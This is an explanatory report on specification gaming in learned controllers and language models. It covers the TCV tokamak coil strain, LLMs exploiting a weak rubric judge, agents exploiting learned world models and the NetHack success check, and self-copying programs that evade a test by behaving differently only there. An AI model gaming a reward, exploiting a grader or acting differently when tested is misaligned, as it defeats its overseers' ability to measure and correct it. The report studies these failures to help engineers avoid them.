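For the two *Riverraid* entries in the table, "No" means that there was no harmful trend with network size, but some agents still gamed the proxy. With the penalty for shooting, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving longer and firing less, while the intended objective was the game score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints, which improved both scores. The agents that gamed the proxy found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, which earned them a high proxy score.

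The other *Riverraid* proxy gave smooth movement too little weight. It also has a "No" in the table, but in the experiment on training time, which appears to have used the same proxy, longer training lowered the intended score. If any form of capability counts, six cases are arguably harmful.

### Correlation between the two objectives

Gaming can occur even when a proxy is strongly correlated with the intended objective. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two scores over 30 runs, first for an agent less than 1% of the way through training and then for the same agent at its highest proxy score. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive at both points, though lower at the second, and gaming still occurred. Pairs with a very high correlation didn't produce gaming. The on-ramp case, which produced some of the worst gaming, was the only one with a negative correlation.

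The on-ramp result doesn't necessarily contradict *Correlated Proxies*, which reports a positive correlation between the proxy and the intended reward in the traffic simulator. That paper measured the correlation moment by moment while the cars followed a model of human driving, whereas Pan and colleagues used whole runs by a learning agent. Average speed can be a good guide to commute times when people drive but become a bad one when an optimiser controls the cars. So an engineer can't validate a proxy just by showing that it matched the intended outcome in the operators' records.

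### Later experiments in the same simulators

*Correlated Proxies* reran the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks. In each, it compared a policy trained on the proxy, a policy trained on the intended reward, and a base policy representing existing practice, such as ordinary human driving. The table gives the median intended reward over five training runs; higher (less negative) numbers are better.

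| Task | Trained on the proxy | Base policy | Trained on the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −43.4 |

Agents trained on the intended reward beat the base policy on all three tasks (right-hand column). So the agents trained on the proxy did not do badly simply because the tasks were too hard for reinforcement learning.

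The units differ between tasks, so we divide the loss in intended reward from training on the proxy by the gain from training on the intended reward itself. In traffic, training on the proxy lowered the intended reward by 55,100 points relative to the base policy, while training on the intended reward raised it by 1,350, a ratio of about 41. The ratio was 18 for insulin and 1.8 for the epidemic.

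Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used the same simulators and reported the same behaviour on the motorway, where autonomous cars blocked the on-ramp. Their epidemic agent kept strict restrictions even when infection rates were low. Both papers support the finding that these proxies lead to bad policies, but neither repeats the comparison between small and large networks, so they add little to the 2022 evidence on capability.

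Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that, after they repaired the proxies, longer training gave equal or better results on the intended objective in the traffic and epidemic tasks but eventually made the insulin results worse. Extra optimisation can therefore be harmless when the objective is good enough, but a repair that works at first may still fail with more training.

### Similar comparisons with language models

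More recent comparisons of weaker and stronger systems come mostly from research on language models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical tasks. The proxy was the score that a fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini, gave their answers. A panel of three stronger models scored the same answers separately as a stand-in for the intended objective.

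All three models reached similar proxy scores, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel, the opposite of the on-ramp result. However, the larger models still exploited the weak judge. As training continued, the judge credited additional criteria that the panel considered unmet, and the share of such criteria grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes. The larger models were more capable, which raised their panel scores despite the exploitation. A panel of language models is also a proxy, and it may share some of the weak judge's mistakes.

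*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found a more harmful effect from a different source of capability, reinforcement learning for reasoning. It compared four pairs of openly available models and reports that this training increased the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%.

Neither result applies directly to a pump or a heating system, but they suggest that "capability" is too broad a term to support a single prediction. A larger model may simply be better at the task, while more optimisation against a flawed score may teach a model to exploit the flaw.

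### Buildings, power grids and factories

Experiments like the one by Pan and colleagues seem to be scarce in industrial control, although the conditions for them exist. A typical reward for a building controller adds an energy cost to a penalty for discomfort, and it becomes a misweighted proxy if the ratio of the two weights is badly chosen. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that this ratio determines the balance between energy cost and discomfort, because the agent maximises the reward exactly as written.

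*Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) uses a reward whose comfort term is zero whenever the building is unoccupied, whatever the temperature. The trained agent heated the building for $37.18 a day with no comfort violations, but a cold building at night wouldn't count as a violation. This is sensible if nobody minds the temperature at night, but if the owner worries about damp or frozen pipes, the reward has the same kind of flaw as one that measures speed only near the merge. The study doesn't test whether an agent would exploit this omission.

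Engineers sometimes find such a flaw before deployment. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the chilled-water valves that cool hotel rooms. Its reward penalises energy use above a target but gives no bonus for using less, because with a bonus the agent could earn reward by closing the valve while the rooms became uncomfortable. The discomfort penalty stops growing once a room is 2 °C from its target, and its weight is 0.4, so the agent loses at most 0.4 points per step for discomfort. Energy has a weight of 0.6, so a bonus of more than two-thirds of a point before weighting would outweigh even the largest discomfort penalty. As with the stopped car, the proxy caps the penalty for a harm that in reality keeps growing. Ali and colleagues explain the lack of a bonus as a design choice and don't report an experiment that compares the reward with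 and without one.

Many benchmarks can't detect gaming because they have only one score. In one *Gym4ReaL* (2025) task, an agent manages the battery of a small electricity network. The reward adds trading profit, battery wear and a penalty for actions that violate physical limits, so the total alone doesn't show whether a higher profit came from more violations. In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) warn that agents may exploit loopholes in industrial rewards, but they evaluate the agents in their simulated recycling plant with the same reward used to train them. A simple hand-written rule beat every trained agent on that reward, so the agents had optimised it poorly.

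*PowerZooJax* (2026) would suit the two-score design better. One of its tasks is to run a data centre's power supply using solar panels, a battery, a diesel generator and a grid connection. The reward covers energy use, cost and carbon emissions, while the benchmark separately reports failures to meet the service, temperature and power-balance requirements. A researcher could train small and large networks on the reward alone and check whether the larger ones cause more failures.

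### How far the results apply to industry

Pan and colleagues wrote the nine proxies to study misspecification, and a different nine could have produced any number of failures. The five failures they found therefore don't mean that about half of industrial controllers will game their objectives. Estimating an industrial failure rate would require a representative sample of real specifications. In a related test, they labelled 38 of 74 policies across five proxies "problematic", but this share isn't an industrial failure rate either. The labels depended on how each policy compared with the others, the set left out ambiguous policies, and the researchers decided how many networks of each size to train.

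In the insulin task, whether a policy counts as gaming depends on which objective the experimenters treat as the intended one. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and cost as the intended objective. *Correlated Proxies*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) all reverse these roles, so an agent that minimises cost fails by neglecting the patient's health. A policy that spends heavily on insulin to prevent emergencies counts as gaming in the original version and as success in the later ones.

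Comparisons between agents are more robust to this problem, but not immune to it. When only the size of the network changes, a consistent difference in behaviour must come from that change, even if the task is artificial. We can observe that the larger networks stopped the cars, tightened restrictions earlier and gave more insulin without choosing an intended objective, but whether these changes count as harm depends on which objective we choose. If we score the original insulin policies on health risk instead of cost, the trend reverses and the larger networks do better.

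The comparisons show that a specification can work well with a weak optimiser and fail with a stronger one, sometimes with little warning. An engineer who upgrades a controller therefore shouldn't assume that an objective is safe just because the old controller behaved well with it. The comparisons don't show that more capable controllers are generally worse. In four of the nine cases, larger networks did no harm by the experimenters' own standard.

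Both scores also come from the same simulator, so an error in it can distort both. This can be a serious problem when engineers build the simulator from operating records. Ali and colleagues built such a simulator for a hotel, predicting the effect of a valve setting by looking up similar moments in the past. For 26 of 45 cooling units, energy use in the simulator fell as the valve opened, although it rose in the raw data. An experiment in that simulator could have given a wasteful policy a good score on both objectives.

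## Reported cases in simulators and on physical hardware

Pan and colleagues put the flaws into their objectives on purpose. Other researchers have found specification gaming by accident, in one case on a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. Coils around the ring produce magnetic fields that hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. If the plasma touches the wall, it loses its energy and can damage the vessel, so a controller must keep adjusting the coils.

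### Training a controller for the TCV tokamak

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV), a research machine in Lausanne with a vessel 1.5 metres high. DeepMind did the work with the Swiss Plasma Center, which runs the machine.

TCV has 19 control circuits. A follow-up paper, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023), lists them as two ohmic circuits, eight coils on the inner side of the ring, eight on the outer side, and one circuit inside the vessel for vertical control. The ohmic coils work like half of a transformer and drive a current through the plasma. The inner and outer coils, called the E and F coils, mainly set the plasma's position and shape.

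Engineers usually calculate the coil currents in advance and add a separate feedback controller for each controlled quantity. These are mostly PID controllers, which respond to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Degrave and colleagues replaced all of this with a single network that reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets all 19 coil voltages, 10,000 times a second.

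The network couldn't learn by trial and error on the real machine. According to Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*, TCV can hold a plasma for three seconds at most and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset. Degrave and colleagues therefore trained the network on 5,000 copies of a simulator running in parallel, usually for one to three days, and then ran it on TCV without further tuning.

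The simulator calculates how the plasma's current and shape respond to the coil voltages, but not how heat moves through the plasma. Instead, the researchers varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile at random between training runs, so that the controller would work across the range of conditions it might meet.

### The reward and the limits

The reward scores each difference between the simulated plasma and its targets from 0 to 1, then combines the scores into one number. Felici (2022), of the Swiss Plasma Center, lists the possible reward components in the talk *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Most describe the plasma, such as its current, position and outline. A few concern the machine: a penalty for voltages outside their limits, the currents in the E and F coils, and the difference between the currents in the two ohmic coils.

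Tracey and colleagues combine the component scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, using the formula

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i e^{\alpha x_i}}.$$

This is an ordinary weighted average when $\alpha$ is zero, and close to the worst score when $\alpha$ is well below zero. For example, two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, but with $\alpha = -5$ the formula gives about 0.11. A controller therefore can't make up for a badly shaped plasma by controlling its current perfectly. But the reward depends only on quantities that have a component, so if no component measures the strain on the machine, the strain can grow without changing the reward.

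Degrave and colleagues also ended a simulated run early, with a large negative reward, when it met certain conditions. They name two operating limits that they enforced this way, the maximum current in a coil and a limit on the edge safety factor. The edge safety factor is the number of times a magnetic field line at the plasma's edge goes around the ring for each turn around the plasma's cross-section, and a plasma becomes unstable if it is too low. Felici adds two more examples of such conditions, a plasma too far from its target and a simulator calculation that failed to converge.

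None of these examples concerns mechanical force on the machine. But Felici's slides list monitoring of coil current and force limits among the simulator's features, so the software may have been able to calculate that force. He doesn't say whether the training used this feature.

### The coils that strained the machine

Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project at DeepMind, described the first controller that worked on TCV in an interview with the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the Swiss physicists hadn't thought possible. But it used coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again because they feared it would eventually break something.

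Dharna and colleagues quote this account as an example of experts forgetting to state a limit that seems obvious to them. The full interview suggests instead that nobody had told the people who wrote the reward about the limit. Riedmiller says that the controller lacked the knowledge "because we didn't know as the designers", a phrase that Dharna and colleagues leave out of their quotation.

The physicists knew about the limit, but with their own controllers, they had little reason to write it down. Degrave and colleagues explain that existing tokamak controllers typically keep the ohmic coils strictly separate from the coils that shape the plasma. If the strain came from mixing the two roles, the old design prevented it automatically, and this built-in limit disappeared when a single network replaced that design. An engineer replacing an older controller could look for such limits by asking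 what the old one could not do.

### What the scientific paper reports

Degrave and colleagues report in *Nature* that the learned controller used a varying combination of ohmic and shaping coils to drive the plasma current. According to the accompanying figure's caption, without a reward for keeping the two ohmic currents similar, the controller tended to use the E coils in place of one of the ohmic coils. This put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure, so the researchers added such a reward for later experiments. The paper doesn't mention the physicists' request that Riedmiller describes, or a first controller that they wanted to retire.

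The two accounts may well describe the same event, but Riedmiller doesn't name the coils, and he talks about keeping the plasma stable, whereas the caption is about driving its current. If they describe different events, the interview is the only source for the one Riedmiller describes.

Accounts of the repair also differ. Dharna and colleagues write that the team removed the coils from the controller's set of actions and retrained it. Riedmiller says in the interview that the controller was constrained not to use the coils "in that way" and then found another strategy. In the figure caption, the repair is an extra reward.

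The published controllers and the later ones by Tracey and colleagues command all 19 circuits, so the team can't have removed any coils permanently. The one exception was an experiment with two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, where the researchers disconnected the vertical control coil because they considered its fast magnetic fields unnecessary for those plasmas. Riedmiller's description of the repair fits an added reward at least as well as it fits the removal of coils.

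The new requirement remained part of the specification. It appears in Felici's list of reward components and in the baseline reward that Tracey and colleagues used a year later. Tracey (2023), in the talk *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also says that the controller must match the plasma's target shape while keeping the ohmic coil currents stable.

The choice of repair matters because removing a coil rules out the bad strategy along with any good use of that coil, while a reward only discourages the strategy. An added reward also competes with the other reward components. When Tracey and colleagues retrained a controller with more emphasis on the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself, the error in the X-point's position fell to 0.29 cm in simulation. The same amount of extra training without the new emphasis left an error of 0.54 cm.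 It gave slightly better control of the plasma's current and outline, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

### Whether straining the coils paid

Overloading pump A lowers the bill in the two-pump station, but it isn't clear that the TCV controller gained anything by straining the coils. Degrave and colleagues note that different combinations of coil voltages can produce the same plasma, so a gentle strategy might have earned the same reward. Training may have settled on the harmful strategy only because the reward didn't distinguish between the two. If so, the case resembles the energy models where wasting electricity in storage scores the same as switching off wind turbines.

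Riedmiller's report that the controller found another strategy after the team added the constraint fits this explanation, since a limit has a shadow price of zero if respecting it doesn't lower the best achievable reward. The report doesn't prove the explanation, though, because the new strategy could have scored slightly lower and still worked well. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the two controllers' rewards in the same simulator. Measurements of the forces would also help, since their size appears in neither Riedmiller's report nor the figure caption.

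When the reward covered only the plasma's position and current, the controller also found an unexpected but useful solution. It made the plasma nearly round, which removed its tendency to drift vertically. Degrave and colleagues recommend a "minimally specified" reward because it leaves the learning algorithm free to find solutions like this one, but such a reward also leaves more limits unstated. They acknowledge that their controllers can't guarantee to avoid a sudden loss of the plasma, and advise adding a protective system, such as a simpler fallback controller, on machines that couldn't tolerate such a loss.

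### Power supplies on TCV and DIII-D

Another problem on TCV was an ordinary model error. When the current in a coil changed direction and the controller requested too little voltage, the power supply could stick at zero current. The simulated power supply was much simpler, with a fixed delay, a fixed bias and a random offset for each run. Degrave and colleagues added a reward for keeping the current away from zero, rather than modelling the fault. The controller then learned to raise the voltage whenever a current had to change direction, so that the current crossed zero quickly.

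Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) modelled the power supplies in more detail when they trained controllers for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Every 250 microseconds, the controller sends a command between −10 and +10 to a device called a chopper, which passes on some share of the power supply's voltage to the coil. The coil voltage doesn't vary linearly with the command, so the simulator calculates its average from the command, the supply voltage and the current already in the coil.

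The wiring is a further complication because a shared conductor joins one end of several coils but has no connection to the ground. Current that flows in through some coils therefore has to return through others. Charge can also build up on the conductor and make it harder to push in more current. Operators can change which coils are active, and the direction of their currents, by rewiring a patch panel. Subbotin and colleagues therefore trained each controller for one wiring arrangement.

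All of this makes the model better at predicting what the coils will do, but it doesn't add a limit on what the machine's supports can bear. The reward that Subbotin and colleagues describe measures how close the plasma is to its target shape and position. A controller trained on that reward could still choose damaging combinations of currents, even with a perfect model of the power supplies. The wiring on DIII-D might happen to make some of those combinations impossible.

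One controller in their experiments failed because its training hadn't covered the test conditions. It had trained on plasmas that cooled down during each simulated run. In the test, the heating was stronger than in the reference case and the controller produced total coil currents 15% lower. The plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall than intended. This wasn't gaming, because a plasma in the wrong place earns less reward. Subbotin and colleagues trained the next group of controllers with temperature and density profiles that stayed constant within a run, and these controllers kept the shape error within about 1.5 cm.

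### Circuits that evolved on real hardware

The tokamak controllers learned in a simulator, which could leave out features of the real machine. Some experiments with evolutionary algorithms used no simulator. A computer configured a real circuit, measured its output, scored it, and made new configurations by altering and combining the best ones. Such a search can't exploit errors in a plant model, but it can exploit anything about the laboratory that affects the score.

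Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an example in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They used an algorithm to connect transistors through programmable switches, with the goal of making a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself. Each test measured the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at that frequency.

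Some of the successful circuits amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating their own oscillations. The score rewarded a strong output, and the signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. Bird and Layzell had not required the circuit to generate the wave itself, though an engineer would consider that part of the meaning of "oscillator".

A longer measurement would have exposed signals that drift or stop, but a steady radio signal would still have passed. Testing the circuits inside a shielded box would have blocked outside radio signals. Bird and Layzell were more interested in the discovery than in fixing the test, because the algorithm had in effect built a sensor without being given one.

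Adrian Thompson's 1996 experiment is harder to classify. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, he evolved a circuit on 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The chip's components respond within nanoseconds, while each cycle of the tones lasts 1 or 0.1 milliseconds. An engineer would normally use a clock to measure such long intervals, but Thompson didn't supply one.

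The evolved circuit performed its task, partly through effects that did not appear in its wiring diagram. Some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. It also performed worse when he loaded the same design into another part of the chip, or when the temperature moved well outside the range in which it had evolved. The design evidently relied on physical details of the part of the chip where it had evolved.

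Thompson had deliberately dropped the usual design rules to see what evolution would do without them, and the circuit did distinguish the tones, so this isn't a clear case of gaming. It would have been if he had wanted a design to manufacture, because his scoring didn't require the circuit to work on other chips. He later scored each candidate on several chips at different temperatures, so that designs that depended on the quirks of one chip would score badly. He could do this without knowing which physical effect the first circuit had used.

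### An aircraft brake and a number too large to store

In the late 1990s, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to write control programs for a simulated arresting system, which stops a landing aircraft with a cable. The programs had to stop the aircraft without putting too much force on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Lehman and colleagues describe the case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of anecdotes.

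The algorithm soon found programs with almost perfect scores, which made Feldt suspicious. The programs were applying forces too large for the memory the simulator used to store them. The stored values wrapped around to zero, so the simulator recorded a lethal jolt as a perfectly gentle stop. For example, a 16-bit counter can hold values up to 65,535, so a force of 65,536 units would register as zero.

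Feldt's objective already penalised excessive force. The fault was in the plant model, which was least accurate where the penalty should have been highest. An engineer could fix it by using a number format that can hold larger values, or by rejecting any run in which a calculation leaves its valid range. The TCV team's rule of ending a run when the simulator fails to converge is a similar safeguard, though it wouldn't catch an overflow that produces a plausible number.

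### An agent that exploited its learned model

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported a case of model exploitation in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to predict what happens next in a simple version of the video game *Doom*, where the player must dodge fireballs. They trained an agent entirely inside this learned model, then tested it in the real game. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

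In the learned model, the agent found movements that stopped the monsters from firing. Sometimes a fireball began to form, then faded as the agent moved. These movements do not have this effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the agent's access to the model's internal state made these tricks easier to find, because the agent could learn how its movements affected the model itself as well as the game it imitated.

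They repaired the problem by making the model's predictions more random, which they controlled with a setting called the temperature:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost to the end in the model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than an agent moving at random, which averaged 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the model. Tricks that depend on a precise error in the model fail more often when the predictions vary. But agents learn poorly in a model with too much randomness, and at 1.30 the real score was lower than at 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber could find a good setting because they could test each agent in the real game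 without risk to anyone. An engineer training a controller for a tokamak or a dam would have fewer chances to test it on the real system.

### Gaps in the rules of games

The *StarCraft II* agents that let the game's built-in software fight for them exploited a different kind of gap. The researchers wanted to measure how well the agents fought, but the score measured how well the units fought, regardless of what controlled them. The researchers closed this gap by changing the boundary rules. An industrial controller could similarly hand control to a fallback system whenever conditions became difficult and still receive credit for the result.

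Dharna and colleagues describe a fault in how a *NetHack* environment checked for success. An agent had to travel down several levels to find a character called the Oracle. The environment recorded success in 40% of runs, although previous methods had often failed to reach the Oracle. The researchers looked at the runs and found that the agent was staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then appear to change shape at random, and sooner or later one beside the agent looked like the Oracle. The environment checked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, so it counted this as success.

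Earlier learning algorithms had used the same environment without finding this trick. The researchers suggest that their method explored more thoroughly because a language model had helped to design its rewards. As in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, good behaviour by weaker agents did not guarantee good behaviour by a stronger one. Similarly, a physical controller might improve a sensor's reading without improving the thing it measures, for instance by warming the air around a thermostat instead of the room.

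Acceptance tests can fail in a similar way. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment by Wilke and colleagues (2001) on self-copying computer programs. The researchers wanted to block any mutation that made a program copy itself faster, so they tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded the faster ones. Copying rates rose anyway. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received inputs found only in the test environment, so they passed the test and copied quickly afterwards.

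### The limits of case reports

Of these cases, only the one on TCV involved a controller running a large physical machine. The evidence for it is an interview and a figure caption, which may describe the same event. This is enough to conclude that a learned controller put unwanted forces on a real tokamak, but not to judge how large the danger was or whether most engineers should expect something similar.

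Case reports also cannot establish a base rate without a count of the projects they came from. If the 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected came from 1,000 projects, 2.6% of the projects produced a surprise worth reporting, compared with 0.026% if they came from 100,000.

The true rate could also be higher than the published cases suggest. People noticed most of these failures because something looked odd, such as an almost perfect score on a hard problem or a success rate far above earlier methods. On TCV, the physicists understood the machine well enough to recognise a dangerous use of the coils. A controller that wears out a pump two years early may never look odd, and a company that notices has little reason to publish the case.

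Recollection also introduces errors, even in a careful collection. Dharna and colleagues attribute to Riedmiller a remark about reinforcement learning "exploiting everything it can" to get reward, but it seems to have come from the host of the TalkRL podcast. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the remark comes at the end of Riedmiller's story, and the next speaker replies "Exactly" before continuing the story. This misattribution is harmless, but the change from "do not use the coils in that way" to removing the coils altogether would matter to an engineer choosing a repair.

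Bird and Layzell, Thompson, and Ha and Schmidhuber described their own experiments in scientific papers, in enough detail for others to examine their explanations. Ha and Schmidhuber also published scores from both the model and the real game, which show how much of the apparent performance was false. Nobody has published such a comparison for the strained coils on TCV. According to the figure caption, the controller "tended to" use the E coils in this way, which suggests it happened more than once, but the caption doesn't include how many controllers the team trained or how many did this.

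## Measurements from controllers running real plants

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have published a comparison that the TCV case lacks, scoring a learned factory heating controller both in its simulator and on the real plant. In simulation, it was 18% cheaper than the existing rule-based controller, but on the plant it cost slightly more and left the heating water further below its target temperature. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines what went wrong.

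### The factory heating network

The trial took place at the ETA Research Factory, a test site where experiments are cheaper and less risky than in ordinary production. Its high-temperature heating network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler, which makes only heat. The factory uses the electricity itself or feeds it into the grid, so the two units are most worth running when electricity is expensive. A storage tank can take in heat at those times and release it later. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the heat producers and the consumers, and the controller has no direct control over it. The water at the top of the buffer should be at 70 °C during production and 55 °C when only the building needs heat.

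The learned controller makes a decision every three minutes. It can turn off the boiler and each heat and power unit, or run each at one of two temperature settings. It can also charge the storage tank, discharge it or leave it idle. This gives $3^4 = 81$ combinations. Local controllers still operate the pumps and valves.

Once a heat and power unit starts, the learned controller can't turn it off for three hours. This rule is stricter than the manufacturer's, which requires only an average runtime of three hours. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer rises above 85 °C or falls below 45 °C (40 °C when only the building needs heat), the old rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back in range.

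The reward combines the monetary costs of electricity, gas and maintenance with penalties for missing the target temperature, switching equipment on, breaking the minimum runtime and ending a simulated run early. The researchers used the rule-based controller as a reference when setting the weights. The learning controller trained on simulated weeks. It received current energy prices and heat demand, but no forecasts of either.

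| | Simulation, rule-based | Simulation, learned | Plant, rule-based | Plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean runtime of heat and power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
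| Summed reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

Dividing the summed rewards by the number of days makes them comparable, since they cover different lengths of time. In simulation, the learned controller scored about 5.5 points a day more than the rule-based one. On the plant it scored about 67 points a day less, and Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to the temperature shortfall.

In simulation, the learned controller cut the average run from 15.6 hours to 4.4, which means about three and a half times as many starts for the same running hours. It still met the manufacturer's requirement but gave up most of the margin that the rule-based controller had left. On the real plant, the two controllers had almost the same average runtime. But a single unit can fit at most six runs of 10.8 hours into 72 hours, so that average comes from very few runs.

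### Constant switching of the storage tank

Both in simulation and on the plant, the learned controller kept the storage tank constantly active, often switching it between charging and discharging. It never used the second heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues explain that the switching steadies the network because the tank's heat capacity slows temperature changes. But the switching doesn't take advantage of changing electricity prices, which is one of the main reasons to have the tank. Like the strained coils on TCV, the tank was probably used in a way its designers hadn't intended.

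The reward penalised "switch-on operations", but Lademann and colleagues don't specify whether a change from charging the tank to discharging it counted as one. On a literal reading it wouldn't, because a tank that is never idle never switches on again. The wear figure in the table covers only the heat and power units. Reversing the tank may therefore not have counted against the controller in either the reward or the evaluation, even though the plant's valves and pumps presumably have to respond each time.

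The researchers built the controller in an open-source framework, and *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, the public data set behind the trial, includes measurements at one-minute intervals from simulated and real runs of the learned controller. An engineer could count the valve's reversals, check whether the reward function penalised them, and ask the manufacturer how many the valve should withstand.

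Lademann and colleagues give three connected reasons for the behaviour. Without forecasts, the controller couldn't anticipate good prices. The reward weights, combined with the delay before stored heat pays off, may not have encouraged long-term savings. The discount factor also gave too little weight to future rewards.

The discount factor matters a great deal here because the controller makes 480 decisions a day. With a factor of 0.99 per decision, a saving one day ahead counts for $0.99^{480}$, or 0.8% of its value. With 0.999, it counts for 62%. The researchers included the factor in an automated search over training settings and judged the results by undiscounted reward, which should have favoured a higher factor if the training could make use of one.

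### Gaming, model error or a weak policy

The results on the plant don't look like specification gaming. A controller that games its specification scores well on the reward it was trained to maximise, but the learned controller did worse on that reward than the old one.

Gaming is more plausible in the simulation, where the learned controller earned a higher reward but average runtime fell by 11 hours. Everything else in the table improved, including the temperature shortfall. If the factory's owner would accept the extra starts to save 1.6 cents per kWh, the controller did what the owner wanted; otherwise, the reward penalised wear too little.

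Model error clearly played a part. Over a two-day check, the simulator's total electricity use was off by 6% and its gas use by 5%. Several of its fitted parameters were at the limits of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of unresolved errors in the model or the measurements. An earlier version had larger errors over 24 hours, at −13.3% for electricity and −11.6% for gas (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*).

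Total energy use is also a fairly weak test, because errors at different times of day can cancel out, while a temperature shortfall depends on having enough heat at the right moment. The conventional controller was running the plant during the 24-hour check. If it was also running the plant during the later check, nobody had tested the simulator under the constant reversals that the learned controller made. Storage tanks work best when the hot water stays above the cold, and the researchers note that three temperature sensors can't accurately show how much heat such a tank holds. If the simulator overestimated how well the plant performed under frequent reversals, it would have made the switching look better than it was.

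The gap between model and plant was much larger for the learned controller than for the rule-based one. The rule-based controller's cost was 0.5 cents per kWh lower on the plant than in simulation, and its temperature shortfall was the same. The learned controller's cost was 1.4 cents higher on the plant, and its shortfall grew by 2.6 K. Either model exploitation or a merely fragile policy would produce this pattern. The simulated and real tests also covered different periods. A fairer comparison would simulate the same three days from the same starting temperatures.

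The policy also had faults that the simulator didn't cause. It ignored electricity prices and left a heat and power unit unused even in simulation, where the model was by definition correct. All three reasons that Lademann and colleagues give would make a policy short-sighted or poorly informed. Most likely, therefore, the policy was mediocre and the simulator partly hid its faults. The storage switching would be a case of gaming if the reversals do damage that the reward left out, but the trial doesn't establish that they do damage or that the reward left it out.

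### How much three days can establish

The plant test lasted three days, and the researchers couldn't give the two controllers the same starting conditions. They controlled the heat demand, the factory's other electricity use and the production mode. They also report costs per kWh rather than in total, which removes some, but perhaps not all, of the effect of unequal starts. Suppose the network needs 3,000 kWh of heat during the test and one controller starts with 100 kWh more in the tanks. That controller gets 3.3% of its heat for free, which is about the size of the cost difference between the two controllers.

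The temperature shortfall is harder to explain this way. A buffer that began 20 K too cold and warmed steadily over nine hours would add 1.25 K to the simple average shortfall over three days. The two controllers differed by 2.4 K, so an unlucky start of this kind could account for about half of the difference. Only a very cold start could account for all of it.

The fallback controller wouldn't have stopped a shortfall of 3.5 K, because in production it acts only when the middle of the buffer falls to 45 °C, far below the 70 °C target at the top. When it acts, the trial continues and the learned controller resumes afterwards, so the learned controller's results can include some hours of operation under the old rules.

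### Cooling commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the longest published field comparison of a learned cooling controller. Researchers from DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, tested a controller called BCOOLER on two chiller plants, which produce the cold water that cools large buildings. One plant served a university campus, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

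BCOOLER learned without a simulator. It trained on records from the plant and retrained every day. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use, and it controlled 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. Every five minutes it went through the following steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 limits on the actions.
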